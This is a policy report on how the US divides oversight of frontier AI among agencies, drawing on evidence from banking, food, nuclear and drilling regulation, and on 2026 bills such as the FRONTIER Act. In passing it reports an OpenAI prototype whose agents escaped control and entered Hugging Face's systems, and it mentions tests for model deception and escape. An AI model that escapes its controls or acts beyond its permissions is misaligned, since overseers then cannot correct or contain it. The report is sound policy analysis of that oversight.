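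Enforcing laws against misuse works less well before anyone has misused a model. Prosecutors can charge a terrorist who used a chatbot to make a toxin, but a prison sentence does not undo the attack, and the victims may be unable to collect compensation from anyone. Waiting to act until harm occurs is more reasonable when an insurer can repay the losses, as with some bank fraud.

Existing law does the least about loss of control, automated AI research and open-weight release. The FTC and the states can respond after an AI agent hurts someone, and the threat of a lawsuit may make developers more careful. But an industry regulator usually needs a product in its industry before it can act, so the agencies that oversee medical devices, cars and banks usually can't act on a model that trains its successor inside OpenAI.

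## Judging whether divided regulation works: evidence from other fields

Dividing authority can leave gaps and cause disputes over clearance, but it can also let one agency catch what another misses. Federal oversight of frontier AI is too recent to show which effect is larger. Banking, food, nuclear power and offshore drilling have much longer records.

### Why a second agency might help

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government protects against the failure of any one agency. Suppose two agencies each test the same 100 dangerous products, and each misses 20. If their errors are independent, the second agency misses a fifth of the 20 that got past the first, so only four reach the public.

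If two agencies check the same 100 dangerous products and each misses 20, about four will get past both, provided their errors are independent. Errors rarely are. If ten of the products have a defect that neither agency knows how to test for, both agencies miss all ten. Each also misses ten of the other 90, and about one of those is missed by both, so about 11 dangerous products get through. If the agencies use identical tests, the number could be 20, the same as with one agency.

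The benefit also depends on who can stop a product. The next table shows the results if errors are again independent and each agency also wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe products.

| Arrangement | Dangerous products that get through | Safe products wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 10% |
| Two agencies, and either can stop a product | 4% | 19% |
| Two agencies, and both must object | 36% | 1% |

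A second agency therefore improves safety only if its objection can stop a product, and it then also stops more harmless products. Neither CAISI nor the NSA can stop a release, so testing by both does not give the public the protection shown in the middle row.

### Why it might make the first agency careless

Landau treated an agency's error rate as fixed. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) instead models agencies that choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politicians who appoint them. In this model, a second agency can help when the first does not share the politicians' goals. If the first agency does share them, adding a second can backfire, because each may leave the effort to the other.

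An example with invented numbers shows how. A careful review misses 20 percent of dangers and a quick one misses 50 percent. Avoiding a disaster is worth 100 points to the agency, and the extra work of a careful review subtracts 20 points. An agency working alone will be careful, because lowering the chance of a missed danger by 30 percentage points is worth 30 points to it, more than the 20 it loses to the extra work.

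If a second agency reviews everything carefully, careful reviews by the first agency lower the chance that both miss a danger from 10 percent to 4 percent. That six-point gain is less than the cost of careful review, so the first agency switches to quick reviews. The second agency's care then lowers the chance that both miss a danger from 25 percent to 10 percent, but this 15-point gain is also less than the cost, so it switches too. With both agencies doing quick reviews, 25 percent of dangers get through, more than when one agency had the whole job.

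The result would change if each agency had to answer for the problems it missed, even those the other agency caught. That requires a record of what each agency concluded before it saw the other's work.

### Why Congress divides authority anyway

The average federal law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to a figure cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. In a 2007 article on overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen treated both overlaps and gaps as choices that Congress makes. Overlap can make agencies compete, which gives an agency that wants to keep its role a reason to show Congress what its rival is neglecting.

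*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) considers several less flattering explanations for why agencies share authority. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new program. Members can then take credit for popular decisions and blame other committees' agencies for failures. Dividing power can also be a compromise. If some lawmakers trust the Environmental Protection Agency to set car emissions standards and others prefer the highway safety agency, a bill that gives both a role may be the only one that can pass. Some overlaps are accidental, arising as Congress adds duties over decades and courts reinterpret the statutes.

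Why responsibility was divided affects how hard the division is to repair. Congressional committees will probably resist a reform that takes away power they sought, but may welcome one that fixes an accidental division. The division of responsibility for frontier AI looks mostly accidental, since most of the laws behind it are older than the industry. However, the committees that oversee the agencies now have power that a reform could take away.

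Freeman and Rossi prefer coordination to merging agencies in most cases. The tools they describe differ mainly in how far one agency can bind another:

- Under optional consultation, an agency may ask for another's advice.
- Under mandatory consultation, it must ask, but can usually decide for itself what to do with the answer.
- Stronger rules make it respond publicly to the advice, or follow the advice unless it can justify doing otherwise.
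- Under a concurrence rule, it cannot act until the other agency agrees.
- Agencies can also sign agreements dividing the work, write rules jointly, or let the White House coordinate them.

A duty to consult can give the advisers something close to a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about major projects, and an agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and a loss in court. The NSA director's duty to consult under Executive Order 14409 is weaker because the order creates no enforceable rights, so the director can disregard the advice at little legal risk.

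### Two examiners for the same bank

The best evidence on how different agencies apply the same rules comes from American banks. Most comparisons of regulators are unreliable because companies can choose a regulator that suits them. If risky banks prefer lenient supervisors, a high failure rate under those supervisors may be due more to the banks than to the supervision.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoided much of this problem by studying banks whose state and federal examiners alternated. After a 1994 law, state officials and a federal agency took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiner was the Federal Reserve for banks that belonged to its system and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the others. The schedule was set in advance, so a federal examiner was no more likely than a state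 one to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

Each bank examination ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. In their 2013 manuscript, they reported that federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. Federal examiners also made 69 percent of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made more of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment.

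Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns, but did not slow their lending. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks prepared for the stricter examination.

State examiners were especially lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks because they hoped to work for them later.

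This is strong evidence that two agencies can apply the same rule differently, but weaker evidence that leniency caused bank failures. A larger gap between a bank's federal and state ratings predicted later distress, and states with larger gaps had more bank failures. But nobody assigned lenient regulators to states at random, and the paper acknowledges that a causal reading would require further assumptions. Bank failures are also an incomplete measure of regulation, because a system with none might be too cautious.

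The comparison shows that federal examiners were stricter than state ones, not that one regulator is better than two. Replacing both with a single state regulator would probably have weakened supervision. A separate test in the manuscript bears more directly on the number of regulators. Before the rotation, federal and state officials both oversaw the banks in every cycle. Compared with similar banks that stayed under federal regulators, the banks in the rotation had lower overhead costs after it began, but they also received better ratings and held slightly less capital. Alternating regulators saved money but made supervision gentler, so some of the duplication that Congress removed had probably been useful.

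### What fragmentation costs companies

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) measured what divided regulation costs companies. It drew on the Federal Register, the daily journal in which federal agencies publish rules, proposals and notices. Software sorted the journal's text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, based on which words tend to appear together.

The researchers then scored each topic by squaring every agency's share of the words, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. The score is 0 if one agency writes all the text, and 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375, if one agency writes 75 percent and another writes 25 percent. Nuclear materials and aviation safety inspection were among the least fragmented topics, with scores of 0.34 to 0.38. Freedom of information, which concerns nearly every agency, scored about 0.95.

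A company's score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by how much of its annual report deals with each topic. If half the report concerns a topic that scores 0.4 and half concerns one that scores 0.9, the company scores 0.65. The final dataset had 60,573 observations, each covering one company in one year, according to Kalmenovitz and colleagues.

Companies whose fragmentation scores rose tended to have higher costs, lower productivity and slower growth the following year, though the effects were modest. In the 2022 manuscript, Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculated that a typical increase in fragmentation (one standard deviation, or 0.027 on the scale) raised overhead by 3.8 percent of a standard deviation. Based on their figures, that is about 1 percent of a company's assets, or roughly $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. The same increase was associated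 with about six fewer close competitors, compared with a median of 26. The published version also reports that small companies were more likely to leave their industry.

Dividing regulation among agencies raised overhead about a fifth less for companies whose main topics were mostly covered by documents the agencies wrote jointly. The researchers conclude that contradictory requirements cost more than repeated ones. For example, a company that must report its pollution to two agencies can send both the same figures unless they require different units.

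The study controlled for the amount of regulation and each company's size and range of business. It also compared companies within the same industry and year, and the results held when the researchers left out companies whose operations had changed a lot. Something else could still have changed at the same time as fragmentation. More importantly, the study did not measure the benefits to the public. If a second agency costs a chemical company $10 million and prevents an explosion that would have cost its neighbors $50 million, the company's accounts show only the $10 million. The researchers caution that their findings are not conclusive about whether federal regulation works.

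Companies facing more fragmented regulation also spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they did not know which agency to lobby, so dividing responsibility may make it harder for an industry to capture its regulators. But government employees were more likely to be promoted when their agencies expanded into topics outside their core expertise, which suggests that some overlap serves officials' careers.

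### Food inspection and cyber reporting

Freeman and Rossi count 15 federal agencies that have a role in food safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most foods, including eggs in their shells, and the Agriculture Department oversees meat, poultry and processed egg products. If a farm sells some eggs in their shells and sends the rest to a factory that makes liquid egg, two agencies set safety standards for eggs from the same hens.

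GAO concluded in 2008 that the food system suffered from "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources". The agencies had 71 agreements with one another by 2010, so the poor coordination was not due to a lack of formal agreements. Congress passed a major food safety law soon afterward but left responsibility divided among the agencies.

The number of agencies does not by itself show that food is less safe. The FDA and the Agriculture Department have expertise in different foods, and a merged agency would still need both. GAO's criticism of how the agencies work together is better evidence, but there is no comparable American system with a single food agency to show how much safer food would be under one.

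Reporting rules for cyber incidents are easier to judge, because much of the duplication has no obvious safety benefit. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies administered 45 reporting requirements. The rules had different deadlines, forms and definitions of an incident. A company might have to report the same attack several times while its security staff were still trying to stop it. The department recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms, which would remove much of this work without abolishing any agency.

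Forty-five reporting rules still left gaps, because most rules of this kind require the victim to report and so fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face poorly. Adding more agencies does not help if their rules all assume that the victim should report.

### When a company chooses its regulator

In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, converted to a thrift, a type of savings institution. This moved its oversight from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, explain that the comptroller's office had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and that the Federal Reserve disliked a risky type of mortgage Countrywide sold. Countrywide was in severe trouble within months, and Bank of America bought it in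 2008.

Countrywide switched regulators too late for the change to have caused most of its bad loans, but the switch shows that a company can escape a strict regulator if the law lets it choose a more lenient one. The problem was that switching ended the old regulators' authority over Countrywide, which would have had less reason to switch if they had kept it. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) argues on these grounds that Congress should have considered more overlap between regulators after the crisis.

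The failure of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, in September 2008 shows that having a second regulator does not ensure timely action. The Office of Thrift Supervision was its main regulator, and the FDIC, which insured its deposits, also had a role in overseeing it. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to late corrective action, which it blamed on inconsistency between the two agencies. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

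AI developers can sometimes avoid a regulator by changing the form of a deal or a release, as with license-and-hire deals and open-weight models, although they cannot pick a regulator by changing their charter. Avoiding a regulator would be harder if rules covered the substance of a transaction or if more than one agency could examine it.

### When one agency has conflicting jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics argued that it neglected safety to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. Nuclear safety still had one main regulator, which no longer had to promote the technology.

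The separation removed a conflict of interest, but it did not ensure that the new regulator was competent. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found serious faults in both the regulator and the plant's operation.

Offshore drilling had a similar problem. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and inspected the drilling. Strict inspections could slow the drilling and so reduce the money it brought in. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, the department divided the three jobs among separate offices.

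The Coast Guard also had safety duties on the Deepwater Horizon, but it was mainly concerned with the rig as a vessel. The disaster began in the well, which was the Minerals Management Service's responsibility. Freeman and Rossi use offshore inspection as an example of how a second agency might catch what the first one misses, but in this case the two agencies were not checking the same equipment.

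Splitting an agency has costs too. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model prompted partly by the oil spill reorganization, concludes that conflicting missions harm an agency's work, but that keeping them in one agency can still be better when the tasks need coordination. For example, a leasing office that knows nothing about safety might sell drilling rights in places where no rig can operate safely.

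Merging agencies does not necessarily solve coordination problems either. The Department of Homeland Security combined parts of more than 40 agencies, but Freeman and Rossi consider it highly debatable whether the merger made them more effective. Years later, GAO found that unclear roles in drug investigations could still lead to duplicated work and endanger officers.

The nuclear and drilling cases are more useful for deciding which jobs to keep apart than for deciding how many agencies AI needs. CAISI has to both test American companies' models and help those companies compete. The Commerce Department promotes exports and also restricts them through BIS. The conflict is milder than at the Minerals Management Service because Commerce is not funded by model sales, but the government's 25 percent share of chip sales to China gives it a comparable financial interest in approving those sales.

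### What carries over to frontier AI

The banking study could compare thousands of examinations because there are thousands of banks. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, so it will be many years before anyone can measure a regulator's effect on AI safety as precisely. Having so few firms also makes coordination easier, since agencies can assign a named official to each company.

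The finding about local economies may apply more strongly to AI than to banks. If state examiners hesitated to downgrade a small bank when unemployment was high, federal officials may hesitate to delay a company whose spending supports national growth. California is a partial counterexample, because it sued OpenAI even though OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. An elected attorney general may have different incentives from a bank examiner, which is a reason to keep state enforcement as a check on federal agencies.

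The cost figures are harder to apply. They come from publicly traded companies, so OpenAI would not have been in the sample. An extra $10 million in overhead is trivial for Nvidia but could be a large share of a startup's budget. The finding that fragmentation discourages new competitors is therefore probably more relevant than the average effect on costs.

CAISI and the NSA should not take turns testing frontier models, even though that would halve the work, because the models change too quickly. A bank that receives a lenient examination will usually still be doing much the same business when the stricter examiner arrives a year later, but a frontier model may be obsolete by then. Joint rules also take a long time to write, so agencies will need agreements they can revise in weeks.

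Few people can test a frontier model well, and dividing them between two agencies weakens both. Suppose one full team would miss 20 percent of dangers. If two half-sized teams made independent errors, each would have to miss less than about 45 percent for them to do better together, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. But they would probably miss many of the same dangers, since both would recruit from the same laboratories and rely on the developer's account of how the model works. Dividing the experts is worthwhile only if the second team knows something the first doesn't, as the NSA does about foreign attackers.

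The banking study also found that poorly funded agencies were more lenient. This probably applies to AI, since a tester without enough staff may have to accept a developer's explanation. This is a good reason to give CAISI more money before asking it to check another agency's work.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues' method would miss much of AI oversight, because letters to single companies, private requests and the August framework do not appear in the Federal Register. Secrecy also makes the competition between agencies that Gersen describes less useful, because Congress cannot compare work it does not see.

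Bank ratings are confidential too, but the regulators kept them in a common format, so researchers with access could later compare the examiners. CAISI and the NSA could also use a common format, with each recording its verdict on a model before seeing the other's. An auditor with clearance would then check both verdicts against what the model did after release. After 20 or 30 models, the auditor could tell Congress how often one agency had caught a danger that the other missed.

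## Choosing between a lead office, a new agency and the present division

Members of Congress are already choosing between designs, though it would take years to learn how often a second tester catches what the first one misses. By early December 2026 they had produced a detailed bill for a lead office, an older bill for mandatory testing, and several outlines without legislative text. None was known to have reached a floor vote. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

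### What a legislator has to settle

A bill has to specify where the responsible office sits, what it may compel companies to do, who can dismiss its head, who pays its staff, and whether state laws stay in force. These choices affect one another. An office that can stop a release needs faster court review than one that only writes standards. If the president can dismiss the office's head at will, state enforcement matters more, because state attorneys general do not answer to the president. An office with broad powers but CAISI's present budget of $10 million would have to accept much of what developers said without checking it.

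The most ambitious design is a licensing agency. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licenses. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license developers. A 2024 bill led by Senator Mitt Romney would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. By May 2025, Altman had changed position and told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

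Most current proposals rely on published safety plans and audits, and would allow a model to be stopped only in an emergency. The states have taken a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law.

### A lead office in the Commerce Department

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. But Speaker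 Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face fines and court orders. CAISI's standards would have stayed voluntary.

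The July bill gives binding power to a new official. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license some of the auditors who check them. A company's duties would grow with its size:

- A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model when releasing it, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
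- If the developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it did.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The incident rule is broader than California's because it also covers loss of control over a model that causes no injury, and incidents during internal use. If the rule had covered OpenAI's prototype, and the company had treated its July 5 discovery as a loss of control, the report would have been due before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

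The computing threshold is less well designed, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better training methods let developers reach today's abilities with a tenth of the computing power, the bill would not cover new models as dangerous as those it covers now.

The bill also gives little detail about the office that would do all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the office. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, but the bill appropriates no money for the work. The only funding in the bill is a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them.

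Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision provides for an Office of AI Security and for corrective orders. These orders would presumably let officials require a company to fix a model without shutting it down, which is the right response to most problems. Congress would still have to appropriate money for the office.

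### The power to stop a model

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a finding would require a material risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes that an AI system commits without human oversight, and models that escape control. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

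Under the bill, the order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, any fix that would remove the danger, and the conditions for lifting the order. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, gave no details of the security concern. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

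That last rule has a gap. Suppose a model can break into one brand of router, and officials expect at most $100 million of damage. That is below the bill's threshold, so officials could argue that the rule does not apply and use an export control letter, as they did against Anthropic. A developer would have less protection when the danger was smaller. Congress could close the gap by applying the procedure to any order meant to keep a model off the domestic market.

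### Other designs in Congress

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The clearest difference from the FRONTIER Act is that states could adopt stronger rules. The announcement does not name the official who would hold the emergency power, and the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

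Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework in October under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and outside testers would then examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who would assign tests for biological and nuclear weapons to national security experts, and tests for deception and escape to outside specialists. This division is sensible because each group has knowledge the other lacks. However, the framework leaves enforcement for later, and without enforcement NIST's standards would bind developers no more than CAISI's do now. Cantwell may chair the committee in January, so it is more likely to consider her ideas than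 it was in October.

The September Senate draft would go further. Stan, citing Reuters, wrote that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, which had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. No text was public at the time, and Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda when Democrats take over in January.

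Hawley and Blumenthal's current bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), would put testing in the Energy Department. The department's laboratories already handle nuclear secrets and have powerful computers, so they could test a model in secure conditions. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require models to pass the tests. It would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress would then have to decide whether officials could reject a model. In September the senators were pressing for a vote and argued in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported.

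A more modest option is to make the Commerce testing office permanent without turning it into a regulator. The House Science Committee's June text of H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would have Commerce set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). This would protect the office from abolition by a new administration, but developers could still refuse testing.

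### Whether a commission can be independent

Advocates of a new commission have usually wanted its members to be free to resist the White House, but *Trump v. Slaughter* largely removed that advantage.

Under the FTC Act, the president may remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935, and Congress gave similar protection to members of many other commissions. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these faults. Slaughter sued, but in June 2026 the Court ruled for the president, who can now remove FTC commissioners at will.

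The case against such protections is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president. FTC commissioners write binding rules, investigate companies and sue them. An AI commission that licensed auditors or suspended models would exercise similar powers, so a law protecting its members would probably fail too. In 2025 the Court distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", but an AI regulator could hardly claim the same history.

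A commission would still have some advantages. Its members would have to vote, and a dissenting member could publish their reasons before being dismissed by the president. A commission outside Commerce would also not share a department with officials who promote technology exports. If the law required three votes to suspend a model, one commissioner loyal to the president could not do it alone. But the president could leave seats empty, and a commission with only two members would be unable to suspend a dangerous model.

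These advantages seem too small to justify the years it would take to set up a new agency. A Commerce office would be no more independent, since under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and could presumably dismiss them. Congress can protect the work better than it can protect the person who does it. It can require officials to record the testers' findings, publish their reasons and notify Congress, and it can give courts and state officials a role. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this. For example, the Secretary would have three days to send each emergency order and any technical assessment to four congressional committees.

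### Private auditors as regulators

The FRONTIER Act would have private organizations do much of the detailed checking. The Under Secretary would license auditors that prove their independence from the AI industry and have an adequate plan for assessing developers. A very large developer would choose a licensed auditor, pay it and give it access to unredacted records. The auditor would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge them. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

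Outside auditors could provide expertise that the government struggles to hire. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

But the auditors would have to apply a very difficult standard. The bill calls protection against catastrophic risk acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose an auditor values a model's benefits at $20 billion and a possible disaster at $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if it is 3 percent, an expected loss of $30 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such chances precisely enough to tell the two apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)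 raised a similar problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose audits and risk evaluations depend on methods "that do not yet exist".

Auditors may also favor the companies that choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings failed. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign the rating agencies, but the final law only ordered a study. For AI audits, Congress could let the Under Secretary assign a licensed auditor, whom the developer would still pay.

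The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a license. An auditor would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. Victims of a disaster could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable because a small auditor could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions, but this protection makes the quality of the government's supervision especially important.

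Each auditor would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and developers might look for the easiest ones. That risk strengthens Tillipman's case for making CAISI a public standards body, with a single standard that companies could read and comment on. Two auditors could still disagree about a model, but a developer or a judge could check their findings against the same standard.

### Keeping the present agencies

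The White House opposes a new regulator. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, it urged Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. President Trump wrote on September 14 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to Solender, and on September 29 he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The administration accepts some government control, and restricted two companies' models in June, but it has preferred to use powers it already holds.

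The best version of this approach would add a coordinating council. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. When the council recommends stricter standards for a risky activity, the responsible regulator must adopt them or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. An AI council could bring together Commerce, the NSA, the Energy Department, CISA and the FTC. It could assign each incident to one agency, settle conflicting requests to developers and keep a common record of test results.

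A president could set up such a council by executive order in weeks, and each agency would keep its specialists. But a council cannot give its members powers they lack, such as clear authority over a purely domestic release, so it would help more where agencies' responsibilities overlap than where no agency has clear authority.

### What would happen to state law

The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws the department considered onerous. By June this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. An executive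 order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress to pass a general rule.

The Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate AI users and set terms for their own purchases.

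California's suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue, because it uses general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state would lose its own incident reporting rule, but its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law. If the US attorney general later sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause, and it would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. For example, if California sued in May for $100 million, and the Justice Department sued in July and obtained a final judgment for $1 million, California could not revive its claim. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* discusses this problem and the objection that the bill would set a federal ceiling.

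Supporters of preemption argue that developers need one set of rules. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform" standards (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must replace the patchwork of state laws, which he calls costly and confusing. A developer releases the same model in every state, so 50 different sets of testing rules would be wasteful.

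So far the differences are small, since New York's list of reportable incidents closely follows California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate to set a strong minimum and let states go beyond it. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the new federal rules might not survive review in court. If a judge struck them down but left the preemption clause in place, developers would have neither the federal duties nor the state duties they replaced.

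State enforcement has also become more important since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because little federal enforcement remains outside the president's control. Congress could reduce duplication by letting a timely federal incident report satisfy every state's reporting rule, while leaving states free to sue and to regulate matters that no federal rule covers.

### Capture, delay and a single point of failure

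A lead office would deal constantly with a few rich companies that employ most of the experts. Its officials might come to share the companies' views or hope to work for them. Divided regulation may offer some protection, since companies whose regulation is more divided tend to lobby less. But the industry has little need to capture agencies that have no power to stop it. A better safeguard is information the companies do not control. The bill would require GAO to report every year on whether the licensed auditors were independent of the industry.

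Employees are another source, but the bill protects them poorly. Any member of the public could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, so ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers have no way to report violations. But as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the bill does not stop a company from firing an employee who reports an incident. The June draft had protected whistleblowers across the industry.

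Critics also fear that a lead office would delay useful products. The FRONTIER Act limits this risk because it requires no approval before an ordinary release. A developer could publish its report and release the model on the same day.

Setting up the system would take longer. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due by August 28, and the first safety frameworks by March 1, 2028. The largest developers would have a year after the first auditor received a license to begin their assessments, so if that happened on December 1, 2027, the assessments might not begin until December 2028. But the Secretary's emergency power would apply immediately, perhaps before the new office had anyone able to examine a model. Congress could avoid this by giving CAISI money and a formal advisory role for the first two years.

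The most serious objection is that one official could fail to act. Suppose an auditor warns the Secretary that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary, worried about the stock market, does nothing. The bill sets no deadline for an answer, and no other federal official could restrict the model because of that risk. Congress could require the Secretary to answer in writing within 72 hours and send the answer to the committees that receive emergency orders. A second official might also need the power to suspend the model briefly while a judge considered the case.

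### The designs side by side

| Design | Who would lead | Power over a model | State frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary for AI Security, Commerce | Secretary can suspend it in an emergency | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Referred to two House committees |
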